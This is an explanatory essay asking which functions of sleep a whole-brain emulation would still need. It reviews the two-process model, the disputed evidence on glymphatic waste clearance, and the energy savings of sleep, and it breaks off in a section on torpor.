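# Which functions of sleep are biological housekeeping and which are computational

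## The question, and what sleep and whole-brain emulation are

Sleep takes up about a third of a human life, and biologists credit it with many benefits. Some concern living tissue, which produces waste, burns fuel and catches infections. Others concern learning and memory, where new lessons can overwrite old ones. Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology that would separate these two groups by copying a particular brain into software, in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original did and, if the approach works, has the original's mind. Which reasons for sleeping would remain for a human brain emulated this way?

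A housekeeping function of sleep solves a problem that arises because the brain is living tissue. A computational function solves a problem that arises from learning, storing or processing information, whatever the brain is made of. A reasonable first approximation is that a brain emulated in software would still need the computational functions but not the housekeeping ones. However, a detailed emulation might also copy the chemistry of tiredness, and a computational problem might have a remedy other than sleep.

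### What counts as sleep

Biologists define sleep by behaviour, since many animals that sleep have no brain waves to record. Fraigne, Torontali and Pressey (2026), in *Looking back*, give the usual criteria: the animal keeps still, adopts a posture typical of its species, responds less to stimuli, can wake, and makes up for lost sleep. The ability to wake quickly distinguishes sleep from coma, but sleep is harder to distinguish from rest. Six of the eight behavioural traits considered in *The Birth of the Mammalian Sleep* (2022) also occur in animals that are awake but resting, and researchers have usually treated the rebound after lost sleep as the only unequivocal sign.

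Even a jellyfish sleeps by these criteria. *Cassiopea*, which has a net of neurons but no brain, pulses more slowly at night and is harder to rouse. Fraigne and colleagues report that when experimenters disturbed it through the last six hours of the night, it made up the lost sleep the next morning. A jellyfish has no cortex, so its sleep cannot serve to move the day's memories into one.

Human sleep has two main forms. NREM (non-rapid-eye-movement) sleep makes up about four fifths of an adult's night, and its deepest stage has large, slow brain waves. In REM (rapid-eye-movement) sleep, brain activity looks much as it does during waking, the muscles go slack apart from occasional twitches, and most vivid dreams occur. According to *Daily rhythms of the sleep-wake cycle* (2012), the two forms alternate in cycles of roughly 90 minutes, about five to a night, with deep NREM sleep concentrated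 in the early cycles and REM sleep in the late ones.

The slow waves of NREM sleep arise when neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fall silent together and then fire together again, usually within about a second. Researchers call the silent stretches OFF periods and the active ones ON periods. In *Structure of cortical network activity across natural wake and sleep states*, Ohyama, Kanda and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in mice fire at about the same rate in ON periods as in waking, though more often in bursts. The OFF periods are the main difference from waking, but they have no agreed formal definition. The candidate OFF periods that *Detection of neuronal OFF periods as low amplitude neural activity segments* (2023) identified in mouse recordings lasted from 8 milliseconds to more than a second.

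After a long time awake, ON periods are short and OFF periods are long and frequent. Towards the end of sleep, ON periods are long, with only occasional, brief OFF periods between them. An electrode on the scalp detects this difference as a change in slow-wave activity, the power of brain waves between about 0.5 and 4 cycles a second during NREM sleep. Slow-wave activity is the standard measure of how much an animal or a person needs to sleep.

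### Sleep pressure and the daily clock

The usual account of when people sleep is the two-process model, which the Zurich pharmacologist Alexander Borbély proposed around 1980. *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces it to an experiment on rats. Borbély and a colleague kept the animals awake for 24 hours, then let them sleep when their body clocks promoted activity. Slow waves increased at once, and again about 12 hours later, when the rats normally rested. One influence seemed to depend on how long the rats had been awake, and another on the time of day. Later experiments showed that the first does not depend on the second, because animals still slept more deeply after sleep loss when experimenters had destroyed their brain clock.

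The influence that tracks time awake is sleep pressure, which builds up in waking and falls in sleep. In the form that Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, set out, sleep pressure *H* runs on a scale from 0 to 1. It climbs towards the ceiling of 1 while a person is awake, quickly at first and then more slowly, and decays towards 0 during sleep:

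Awake: d*H*/d*t* = (1 − *H*)/*R*, so that *H*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *H*₀)·e^(−*t*/*R*)

Asleep: d*H*/d*t* = −*H*/*F*, so that *H*(*t*) = *H*₀·e^(−*t*/*F*)

Here *H*₀ is the pressure at the start of the episode, *t* is the number of hours since then, and *R* and *F* are the time constants of the rise and the fall. Sleep begins when *H* reaches an upper threshold *U* and ends when it falls to a lower threshold *L*. The daily clock moves both thresholds up and down together: *U* = *U*₀ + *aC*(*t*) and *L* = *L*₀ + *aC*(*t*), where *C*(*t*) is a wave with a period of about a day and *a* sets how far the thresholds swing. The thresholds are high in the daytime, so a person can stay awake at a pressure that would put them to sleep at night.

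With the clock switched off (*a* = 0), the equations give the length of each episode. Time awake is *R* × ln[(1 − *L*)/(1 − *U*)] and time asleep is *F* × ln(*U*/*L*). The standard human values are *R* = 18.2 hours, *F* = 4.2 hours, *U* = 0.67 and *L* = 0.17. Waking then lasts 18.2 × ln(0.83/0.33), or about 16.8 hours, and sleep lasts 4.2 × ln(0.67/0.17), or about 5.8 hours. The whole cycle takes 22.6 hours, compared with 24 hours when the clock is on.

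The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect of a missed night. In Borbély's first human experiment, the volunteers stayed awake for 40.5 hours. Starting from 0.17, sleep pressure would by then have reached about 0.91, and it would take about 7.1 hours of sleep to come back down. Nearly 24 extra hours awake would add a little over one hour of sleep, but sleep depth changes more. In the volunteers' recovery sleep, slow-wave activity started higher than on an ordinary night and fell along the same kind of exponential curve, with the same time constant. Deeper sleep can therefore make up for lost NREM sleep, whereas Borbély found that lost REM sleep has to be made up with extra time in REM.

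The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. According to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* (2021), they come from a study of eight healthy people. Skeldon and Dijk note that a related model with a time constant of about 45 hours produces similar sleep patterns, and nobody has found anything in the brain that corresponds to the height of the thresholds. The equations also don't specify what *H* is. Skeldon and Dijk say it could be a chemical or a property of the connections between neurons, and a later section covers the evidence for each. An emulation could hold *H* as a single number in memory. The equations would predict when that emulation felt sleepy, but not what would go wrong if someone fixed the number at zero.

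### Whole-brain emulation and its levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, still supplies the field's definitions. It describes emulation in three stages: scanning the structure of a particular brain, turning the scan into a model of the brain's parts and their connections, and running the model on a computer with a simulated body. The builders would need an inventory of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to understand how the brain thinks.

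An emulation could therefore inherit sleep without anyone programming it. Sandberg and Bostrom give a slow-wave sleep state as an example of the activity a working emulation should produce.

An emulation matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. It could also generate complaints of tiredness at midnight with nothing inside it that corresponds to sleep pressure.

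It is unsettled how much of the brain's causal detail an emulation must reproduce. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of emulation, each defined by the finest detail it models.

| Level | Finest thing modelled |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
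| 4 | Spikes of single neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

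In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two hoped that a coarser level would work, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. All of them assumed what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level the larger dynamics stop depending on the finer ones, as the logic of a computer does not depend on the path of each electron. The choice of level matters a good deal for sleep, because a level 6 emulation would track the buildup of metabolites, while a level 4 emulation contains none.

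This remains far off for humans. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the largest brain map to date, covering the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues found only proofs of concept for mice and people, and the largest piece of human brain anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre.

### A test in two parts

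For each proposed function of sleep, we can ask whether an emulation would have the problem that sleep solves and, if so, whether it would need sleep to solve it.

The answer to the first question can depend on what the emulation does as well as on its level of detail. In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who heads the company Eon Systems, announced a digital fly. The model described in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) has four ingredients: the graph of connections, the weight of each connection as estimated from its number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the wiring was static and that the simulated body came with its walking and grooming already programmed. Nothing in such a model changes with experience, so new learning cannot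 overwrite old learning and the computational reasons for sleep don't arise. A human emulation built this way would be a person who could form no lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues set a higher standard for what they call a minimal brain emulation, which must include connections that grow and disappear. An emulation that met this standard might well have the problems of a learning brain.

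For the second question, an experiment on mice shows how the remedy can occur without sleep. Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, kept mice awake for five hours by giving them new objects to explore. In the last half hour, they used light to control genetically altered neurons, imposing sleep-like OFF periods on a patch of cortex in one hemisphere while the mice stayed awake. When the mice later slept, slow-wave activity in the first hour was lower in that patch than in the matching patch on the other side. Steadily reducing the neurons' firing by about the same total amount had no significant effect. The benefit seems to have depended on the neurons alternating between firing and silence, not just on their firing less.

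The team then tested memory. Mice explored a floor with one texture and, a day later, a floor on which half the texture was new. A mouse that remembers the first floor spends more time on the new half. Mice kept awake for the hour straight after the first visit did poorly on the test. Mice kept awake for that hour with OFF periods imposed on both hemispheres did as well as mice that had been free to sleep. For this task and this hour, the mice needed the activity pattern but did not need to be asleep. The deprivation covered only one hour of the 24, so the result does not show that a mouse could give up sleep altogether.

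Sleep involves a benefit, a signal and an activity, which usually occur together but need to be distinguished. The benefit is what sleep achieves, such as a lasting memory. The signal is whatever indicates to the brain that sleep is due, which the two-process model represents as *H*. The activity is what the sleeping brain does to deliver the benefit, such as alternating between ON and OFF periods. Nourishment, hunger and eating are related in the same way. A patient who eats nothing can be nourished through a drip. A patient whose appetite is suppressed by a drug still needs food. Deleting sleepiness from an emulation would be harmless if the emulation no longer needed the benefit or got it some other way. Otherwise, it would be like suppressing the appetite of someone who still needs to eat. Slow-wave activity makes the three easy to confuse because researchers use it to measure the signal,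 and it may also deliver the benefit.

### Why a function of sleep is hard to establish

Most evidence about what sleep is for comes from observing what happens during sleep or what fails without it. Both methods can mislead because a sleeping animal is also lying still, fasting and usually in the dark, and any of these might explain a change an experimenter finds. For instance, Fraigne and colleagues leave open whether the repair of damaged DNA helped to drive the evolution of sleep or is a by-product of inactivity.

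Sleep deprivation experiments are hard to interpret because the method used to keep an animal awake may itself affect the animal. Bringmann (2019), in *Genetic sleep deprivation*, observed that animals whose genes make them sleep less typically show milder effects than animals kept awake by stimulation. Perhaps the stimulation causes part of the harm in ordinary deprivation studies, or perhaps, as Bringmann suggests, animals that have lacked sleep all their lives have found ways to compensate. Interfering with the molecules that regulate sleep is also inconclusive because, as *Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep* (2016) points out, the same molecules have other functions in the body.

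*Is Sleep Essential?* (Cirelli and Tononi, 2008) argues against the "null hypothesis" that sleep has no essential function, and that animals sleep simply when they have nothing more pressing to do and staying put is often safer than roaming. Its grounds are that sleep is universal and tightly regulated, and that animals suffer when they lose it. Allan Rechtschaffen, whose rats died of sleep loss, remarked that if sleep serves no vital function it is "the biggest mistake the evolutionary process has ever made" (quoted in Mignot, 2008, *Why We Sleep*). *Most sleep does not serve a vital function* (Geissmann and colleagues, 2019) later gave the sceptics some support from fruit flies, though its conclusion leaves open that some sleep is vital.

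Even a real benefit of sleep need not be the reason it evolved. Freiberg (2020), in *Why We Sleep*, proposed that sleep began because no body can be at its best both by day and by night, so animals had to evolve a daily switch between an active form and an inactive one. Krueger and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep function*, weighed six theories and favoured changing the connections between neurons as the original function. They thought that saving energy and defending against infection were probably added later.

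The order in which sleep's functions evolved matters less for emulation than it does for biology. Even if Freiberg is right that sleep began for a reason that doesn't apply to computers, evolution has since had hundreds of millions of years to give sleep other functions. An emulation of a present-day human brain would inherit any dependence on sleep that resulted.

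## Clearing waste from the brain

Waste removal is the clearest candidate for a housekeeping function, since only living tissue makes this kind of waste. Brain cells release by-products, including the proteins amyloid-beta and tau, into the fluid between them. Both proteins accumulate in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Elsewhere in the body, lymph vessels carry stray proteins away for the liver to break down. The brain has no conventional lymphatic system, so its waste must leave by another route. One group of researchers has argued since 2013 that most of this waste leaves during sleep, but another group reported in 2024 that sleep slows its removal.

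### The glymphatic model

Maiken Nedergaard, a neurologist at the University of Rochester, and her colleagues named the proposed route the glymphatic system. The "g" stands for glial cells, the non-neuronal cells that support the brain, and the rest of the word refers to the lymphatic system, according to Scientific American's *How Your Brain's Nightly Cleanse Keeps It Healthy*.

In this model, cerebrospinal fluid, the clear liquid that surrounds the brain, flows inward through narrow spaces around the arteries. The end-feet of astrocytes, a type of glial cell, form the outer walls of these spaces and contain water channels called aquaporin-4. Fluid passes through the channels and the gaps around them into the tissue, where it mixes with the fluid between the cells and picks up dissolved waste. The mixture then drains into similar spaces around the veins and leaves the brain.

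The least certain step is the middle one, in which fluid is thought to flow through the gaps between cells. According to Thomas (2022), in *Theoretical analysis of wake/sleep changes in brain solute transport*, this flow is controversial, though the inflow along arteries is well established. The fluid might instead stay in the sleeves around the vessels while waste reaches it by diffusion, the random drift of molecules from where they are concentrated to where they are scarce. The gaps are too small for non-invasive imaging to resolve, and invasive methods suppress the flow they are meant to detect.

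### Evidence that sleep speeds removal

The claim that sleep opens this route comes from *Sleep drives metabolite clearance from the adult brain* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2013), which Science in the Classroom's *Deep clean your brain in one easy step* reprints with notes. In Nedergaard's laboratory, Xie and colleagues infused a fluorescent dye into the cerebrospinal fluid of sleeping mice and used a microscope to watch it spread into the cortex. They then woke each mouse by gently moving its tail and infused a different-coloured dye. Over half an hour of imaging, about 95% less dye entered the tissue when the mice were awake.

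To find out why, the team measured the gaps between cells. They released an ion from one fine electrode and recorded its concentration at another, about 150 micrometres away. The smaller the gaps, the more concentrated a given dose of the ion becomes. The gaps took up 14.1% of the volume of the cortex in four awake mice and 23.4% in six sleeping mice. This difference is the source of the often-repeated figure of a 60% increase. The team had recorded from the sleeping mice at midday and the awake mice in the evening, so time of day might have contributed. However, when they anaesthetised ten mice in the evening, the gaps in those mice grew from 13.6% to 22.7% of the volume.

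Noradrenaline, a chemical that helps keep the brain awake, seems to control the size of the gaps. Blocking its receptors in the cortex of awake mice widened the gaps to 22.6% and made the cortex's electrical activity more sleep-like.

These results concern how easily fluid enters the brain. To measure removal, Xie and colleagues injected radioactively labelled amyloid-beta into the cortex of mice that were awake, asleep or anaesthetised, then killed the animals between ten minutes and four hours later and measured how much was left. The sleeping mice cleared it about twice as fast as the awake mice. The result was similar for inulin, an inert substance with no known way out of the brain except in the fluid. The analysis covered 77 mice, but only three to six at each time point.

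Wider gaps would help only if fluid flows through them. Thomas calculated what should happen when the gaps' share of brain volume, α, rises from 0.141 to 0.234. He assumed that the extra fluid comes from shrinking astrocytes and contains no amyloid-beta, so it dilutes the waste already in the gaps. Dilution weakens diffusion, but wider gaps also offer less resistance to flow:

Waste carried by diffusion ∝ 1/α^(1/3)

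Waste carried by flow ∝ α^(5/3)/(1 − α²)

With the mouse values, transport by diffusion falls by about 16%, while transport by flow rises by a factor of 2.4, close to the increase in clearance that Xie and colleagues measured. The match supports the idea that fluid flows between cells, but the calculation assumes that this flow exists and that the pressure driving it stays the same in sleep. Estimates of how easily fluid can pass between cells in the mouse brain differ more than a hundredfold, and critics have used the low estimates to argue that any flow must be negligible.

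In early versions of the model, the pulsing of arteries with each heartbeat drove the flow. Hauglund and colleagues (2025) proposed a much slower pump in *Norepinephrine-mediated slow vasomotion drives glymphatic clearance during sleep*. During NREM sleep in mice, noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) rises and falls about once every 50 seconds, as Hauglund told PsyPost in *Scientists show how common sleep aid disrupts brain's natural cleaning process*. The brain's arteries tighten and relax in time with it, and cerebrospinal fluid moves into the brain as the volume of blood falls.

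These linked rhythms predicted clearance better than anything else the team measured. When the team used light to stimulate the locus coeruleus, the brainstem nucleus that supplies noradrenaline, the blood vessels and the fluid changed in opposite directions. Making the arteries oscillate increased the inflow nearby. The sleeping pill zolpidem suppressed both the noradrenaline rhythm and the flow, so a mouse can be asleep and still lack much of the fluid movement that normally comes with sleep.

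These experiments provide good evidence that slow changes in the arteries push fluid into the brain, but weaker evidence that this removes more waste. As Thomas points out, faster flow around the arteries would do little to speed clearance if waste still had to cross the tissue by diffusion, because diffusion would be the slowest step and would limit the overall rate.

Nedergaard's later review in *Science*, *The oscillatory biology of sleep* (2026), proposes that chronic stress, depression, cardiovascular disease and ageing raise the risk of dementia partly by disturbing the same rhythm. According to ScienceAlert's *One vital bodily function could link many dementia risk factors*, serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine rise and fall together with noradrenaline during NREM sleep. The review does not establish that poor sleep causes dementia.

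### Evidence that sleep slows removal

The main challenge came from Miao, Luo and colleagues at Imperial College London, in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia* (2024). They injected dye into male mice's brain tissue, where waste originates, instead of into the cerebrospinal fluid. They injected it into the caudate putamen, deep in the brain, and used an optical fibre to record its arrival in the frontal cortex, about three millimetres away.

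They first measured how fast molecules spread through the cortex. They waited until a dye with fairly large molecules had spread and its level was changing only slowly, then shone bright light through the fibre for 30 seconds to bleach the dye near the tip. Unbleached dye then moved in from the surrounding tissue, and they used the speed at which the glow returned to calculate the rate of spread, called the diffusion coefficient.

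The average was 32.1 square micrometres per second, and it did not differ significantly between waking, sleep and sedation, or between day and night. The team estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 35%, or a change in flow of more than 0.5 micrometres per second. An earlier analysis that Thomas cites put the flow between cells at about 50 micrometres per minute, or 0.8 per second. The method should have detected a flow that fast if it started only in sleep, but it could have missed a smaller change, or neighbouring currents running in opposite directions.

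The second experiment measured clearance, using a tiny amount of a smaller dye. When dye spreads by diffusion alone, the time at which its concentration peaks at the fibre depends on how fast it diffuses, and the height of the peak can be calculated. If the brain is also removing dye, the peak is lower. Miao and colleagues first showed that their equation correctly predicted the spread of dye in a gel, from which none could escape. For living brains they added a term for removal:

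Fraction cleared after time *t* = *t*/(*t* + *τ*)

Here *τ* is the time the brain takes to clear half the dye. In control mice injected with saline, the peak came after two to three hours, when the brain had cleared 70 to 80% of the dye. Assuming 75% clearance at two and a half hours gives a *τ* of about 50 minutes.

Clearance was lower in sleep than in waking, and markedly lower under each of three anaesthetics. The timing of the dye's peak did not change significantly, so the dye was spreading at the same speed but less of it was leaving. Clearance also tended to be lower when slow brain waves were stronger, though the correlation was weak. As a check, the team froze and sliced the brains of other mice three or five hours after the injection, and found more dye in sleeping and anaesthetised animals than in awake ones.

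### Faster entry or slower exit

The amount of dye in a piece of tissue depends on how fast the dye enters and how fast it leaves. If dye enters at a steady rate *a* and a fraction *k* of what is there leaves each minute, the level settles at *a*/*k*, so either doubling *a* or halving *k* doubles it. Xie and colleagues found more dye in the cortex of sleeping mice and concluded that it was entering faster. Miao and colleagues argue that it could equally have been leaving more slowly. They say the same ambiguity affects almost all the evidence for better clearance in sleep, because researchers put the tracer into the cerebrospinal fluid.

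The objection is sound in principle, but slower exit from the tissue seems unable to explain the whole difference in dye reported in the 2013 paper. With a *τ* of 50 minutes, an awake brain would clear about 38% of its dye in half an hour. Even if a sleeping brain cleared none, the awake brain would hold only 38% less dye, whereas the observed difference was about 95%. This comparison is rough because it involves different dyes in different places. The dye might also have drained from the cerebrospinal fluid of awake mice before it reached the tissue, and other work has found that anaesthetics markedly slow the drainage of this fluid.

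The amyloid-beta experiment is even harder to reinterpret, because Xie and colleagues injected the protein into the cortex and measured how much remained. If it left more slowly during sleep, more of it would have remained, but they found less. On this point the two laboratories' results conflict, as well as their interpretations.

Nedergaard and other defenders of the model objected to the new study as soon as it appeared. In March 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published a critical commentary, *A curious concept of CNS clearance*, along with *Reply to: A curious concept of CNS clearance* by Franks and Wisden (2025), two of the study's senior researchers. The Transmitter's *New method reignites controversy over brain clearance during sleep* had already reported the main points of disagreement in 2024.

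One objection is that putting a needle into the brain damages it and that injecting fluid raises the pressure inside the skull. Jonathan Kipnis, an immunologist at Washington University in St. Louis, said this is why his own group injects tracers into the cerebrospinal fluid. The objection has some merit, particularly for the diffusion experiment, in which the Imperial team infused about ten microlitres of dye, although they waited about six hours before measuring. For the clearance experiment they infused half a microlitre, and they took the high clearance in the control mice as a sign that the normal mechanisms still worked. The objection also applies to the 2013 amyloid-beta result, which depended on an injection into the cortex.

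Nedergaard objected that the sleeping mice were recovering from being kept awake for five hours, so the study did not measure natural sleep. That is true, but recovery sleep is unusually deep, and the glymphatic account predicts that deep NREM sleep should help clearance. She also argued that tracking dye from one part of the brain to another cannot show that it has left the brain. The measurements from sliced brains partly address this objection, because they showed how much dye remained over a much larger region. In a comment on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, Kipnis and colleagues pointed out that the team had not sliced any brains immediately after injection to check that all the groups started with the same amount of dye. They were also concerned that the team had discarded recordings that fitted the theoretical curves poorly, which could bias the results.

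Franks told The Transmitter that the earlier findings "can be accounted for equally well by reduced clearance". Jason Rihel, a geneticist at University College London who had worked on neither side, thought the concerns about pressure and injection were valid but found the modelling and the gel tests compelling. He noted that the new study used inert dyes, whereas some earlier studies tracked amyloid-beta, and that different molecules might leave the brain at different rates. Miao and colleagues make a similar concession about larger molecules.

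The review *Astrocytes at the heart of sleep* lists other possible reasons for the conflict, including the rate and volume of injection and the choice of anaesthetic. The anaesthetic cannot explain all of it, because both teams used a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, and one found that it sped up clearance while the other found the opposite. Kipnis has suggested an experiment that might settle the matter without injections, using mice genetically modified to produce a tracer in a chosen part of the brain at a chosen time.

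### Evidence from people

The closest human equivalent to the mouse experiments is to inject a contrast agent into the spinal fluid as a tracer and follow it with MRI scans over hours or days. In *Modifiable glymphatic-related brain clearance physiology in humans*, Wrzesień, Pobozy and colleagues (2026) consider this the most direct human measure of large-scale tracer transport, and report that a night without sleep impaired clearance of the tracer. Later sleep did not fully make up the deficit, according to *From run-to-failure to condition-based care*.

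This is evidence that sleep loss changes how a substance moves through the human brain, but the scans cannot distinguish diffusion from flow or removal from dilution. The contrast agent also may not behave like the brain's own waste. Miao and colleagues include this kind of human study in their criticism because the contrast agent starts in the cerebrospinal fluid.

Another approach follows proteins that the brain itself makes. In a randomised crossover study of 39 people, morning blood levels of several forms of amyloid-beta and tau were higher after a night of normal sleep than after a night of sleep deprivation. Using a model of the body's fluids, the researchers attributed part of the difference to faster transport from brain to blood. Wrzesień and colleagues caution that blood levels also depend on how much of these proteins the brain produces, how leaky the barrier between brain and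 blood is, and how quickly the rest of the body clears them.

*The new science of sleep* cites a rise in amyloid-beta and tau after lost sleep as evidence that sleep removes them, whereas the crossover study cites a rise after normal sleep as evidence for the same thing. Both interpretations can be correct if the first rise is in the brain or its fluid and the second is in the blood, since faster export would lower levels in the brain and raise them in the blood. But neurons may also release more amyloid-beta during waking, so a higher level in the brain after a sleepless night could reflect extra production, with no change in clearance.

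Less invasive measures are easier to repeat but say less about removal. Wrzesień and colleagues describe the limits of several:

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast agent injected into a vein | Exchange between blood, cerebrospinal fluid and brain tissue | How much waste leaves; little of the agent reaches the cerebrospinal fluid, and the kidneys affect the signal |
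| MRI of fluid speed | Movement of cerebrospinal fluid, usually in the large spaces in and around the brain | Whether more fluid enters the tissue or carries anything away |
| Diffusion index known as DTI-ALPS | The direction in which water diffuses in white matter near the brain's fluid-filled cavities | Whether fluid is flowing at all; crossing nerve fibres can raise the index |
| Wearable sensor of electrical resistance | Changes related to the water content of brain tissue | Whether any particular substance has moved |

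The human results suggest that sleep helps clear waste from the brain, mainly because the spinal tracer and blood protein findings agree despite having different weaknesses. No study has yet shown that a change in clearance improves anyone's memory or slows a disease. Even Hauglund and Nedergaard (2025), in *Is glymphatic clearance the secret to restorative sleep?*, call for better ways to measure the process in people.

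### Waste in an emulated brain

The outcome of this dispute does not matter for an emulation. A computed neuron is a set of numbers that a program updates, and updating them produces no amyloid-beta. The computer does produce heat, but its cooling system removes it whether the emulated person is awake or asleep. Waste removal therefore fails the first part of the test, because the problem it solves does not arise in an emulation.

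The exception is an emulation detailed enough to include the waste. Level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale models spikes and synapses but not amyloid-beta. Level 7 tracks protein concentrations, which could include that of amyloid-beta. If the builders included its production but not its removal, the simulated concentration would keep climbing and might eventually disrupt the simulated synapses. To prevent this, they could model the fluid, the arteries and the noradrenaline rhythm that supposedly pumps waste out, or they could have the program reset the concentration to a healthy value every second. Only the first option might require sleep, and the builders could avoid that requirement by choosing the second.

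Deleting waste would not repair existing damage. An emulation made from a scan of a person with Alzheimer's disease would start without the neurons and synapses that person had already lost.

The builders would also have to be careful about what else they deleted. Xie and colleagues expected the size of the gaps between cells to affect how neurotransmitters such as glutamate spread, so a model that includes those gaps would need a value for their size, even with no waste to wash out. Removing NREM sleep as a whole would require the same care, because its slow waves may also weaken synapses, a separate proposed function that could still matter in software.

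The dispute affects how much of sleep remains to be explained. Hauglund and Nedergaard propose that clearance may be a key part of what makes sleep restorative. If so, an emulation could do without a large part of what sleep does for people. If Miao and colleagues are right that sleep slows clearance, some other benefit must make sleep worth its risks, and an emulation might still need it.

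## Saving energy, defending against infection and repairing DNA

Biologists have proposed that sleep, besides removing waste, saves energy, helps the body fight infection and gives neurons a chance to repair their DNA. An emulation needs no calories and has no pathogens or DNA, so all three look like housekeeping functions that it could do without. Defending against infection is the doubtful case, because TNF, an immune signalling protein, also helps neurons adjust the strength of their connections.

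### How much energy sleep saves

People use less energy asleep than awake, partly because they are lying still. To isolate the effect of sleep itself, Jung and colleagues (2011), in *Energy expenditure during sleep, sleep deprivation and sleep following sleep deprivation*, compared sleeping with lying awake in bed. Seven healthy young adults spent three days in a sealed room, where the team calculated their energy use from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their breath. They had one ordinary day, with 16 hours awake and eight hours of sleep, then 40 hours awake, then eight hours of recovery sleep. Scott's *Calorie-wise, sleepless nights resemble long walks*, an account from the University of Colorado, where the study took place, reports that they stayed in bed throughout and spent the sleepless night watching films, reading and talking.

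The volunteers used about 32% more energy on the sleepless night than on the ordinary one, but only about 7% more over the full 24 hours. Science News' *Tallying the caloric cost of an all-nighter* puts the difference for the night at 161 calories, which implies that a volunteer used roughly 500 calories in a night of sleep and 660 in a night awake. It also reports that volunteers used 228 fewer calories on the recovery day than on the sleepless day, and 96 fewer than on an ordinary day. They therefore used about 132 more calories on the sleepless day than on an ordinary one. Scott's figure of 135 is probably this 24-hour difference, although Scott attributes it to the eight hours of the night.

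By any of these figures, a night's sleep saves about as much energy as a glass of milk contains. The volunteers used 132 extra calories on the sleepless day but saved 96 on the recovery day, a net increase of about 36 calories over two days. Milder sleep loss seems to have an even smaller effect. In the crossover trial *Effect of shortened sleep on energy expenditure, core body temperature, and appetite*, people who slept for 3.5 hours instead of seven used about 13% more energy during the night, but their total over 48 hours did not change significantly.

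Kenneth Wright, who led the Colorado study, thinks the energy saving is large enough to matter. He points out that eating 50 extra calories a day can eventually make a person obese, and that the volunteers would probably have used more energy during the sleepless night if they had been free to walk around. A saving of 7% could help a wild animal that is short of food. But a sleeping animal loses time for feeding and mating and is easier for predators to catch, so the saving would have to outweigh those disadvantages.

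### Energy for repair

Wright also asked why people don't save more energy in sleep, and suggested that the body uses some of the saved energy for other processes. The energy-allocation hypothesis develops this idea. Its supporters argue that researchers have underestimated the saving by considering only the fall in metabolic rate. A sleeping animal makes more protein, repairs more cell membrane and increases some immune functions, while using less energy to find food and stay alert. The benefit would come from dividing these tasks between sleep and waking.

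Schmidt, Swang and colleagues (2017), in *State-dependent metabolic partitioning and energy conservation*, turned the hypothesis into a mathematical model. They compare an animal to a machine that uses energy both to run and to maintain itself. Running the machine creates a need for maintenance, and so, to a lesser extent, does the maintenance. The backlog, which they call biological debt, *D*, changes in outline like this:

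d*D*/d*t* = *p*_W·*r*_W + *p*_B·*r*_B − *x*_B·*r*_B

Here *r*_W is the rate of energy use for waking effort, such as feeding and avoiding predators, and *r*_B is the rate of energy use for maintenance. *p*_W and *p*_B determine how much new maintenance each kind of energy use makes necessary, and *x*_B determines how much maintenance a unit of *r*_B completes.

The team then asked how much energy different animals would need to keep their average debt at the same level. An animal that sleeps for eight hours with its metabolic rate down by 30%, but the same mix of tasks as when awake, uses 7.5% less energy than one that never sleeps. This is close to the saving Jung and colleagues measured. If the animal also shifts as much maintenance as possible into sleep, the saving rises to about 37%. Dividing the tasks between sleep and waking saves 35% even if the metabolic rate does not fall.

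Nobody has measured a saving of that size in an animal. Schmidt and colleagues reply that a short sleep-deprivation experiment could not reveal it, because a person who misses one night still has a body that divides its work between day and night. That is a fair point, but the model's comparison favours sleep because the sleepless animal forages and watches for predators around the clock, whereas the sleeping animal does less of both for eight hours. Some of the 37% comes from this reduced activity, and an animal that only rested might save part of it too. Latifi, Adamantidis and colleagues argue in *Sleep-Wake Cycling and Energy Conservation* (2018) that quiet rest would save less than sleep because a resting animal still spends energy on waking functions, but the size of the difference would have to be measured.

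In the model, biological debt rises during waking and falls during sleep, following curves similar to those for sleep pressure in the two-process model. With less than four hours of sleep a day, the debt never stabilizes. The brain's sleep pressure may track something like this debt, but the similar curves are weak evidence for that, since many quantities rise quickly at first and then level off.

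### Why animals sleep deeply after torpor

Some mammals can save much more energy by entering torpor than by sleeping. In torpor, they let their body temperature fall and their metabolism slow, by more than 90% in hibernation. They usually enter torpor from NREM sleep and look asleep during it. If sleep mainly served to save energy, an animal coming out of torpor should need little sleep.

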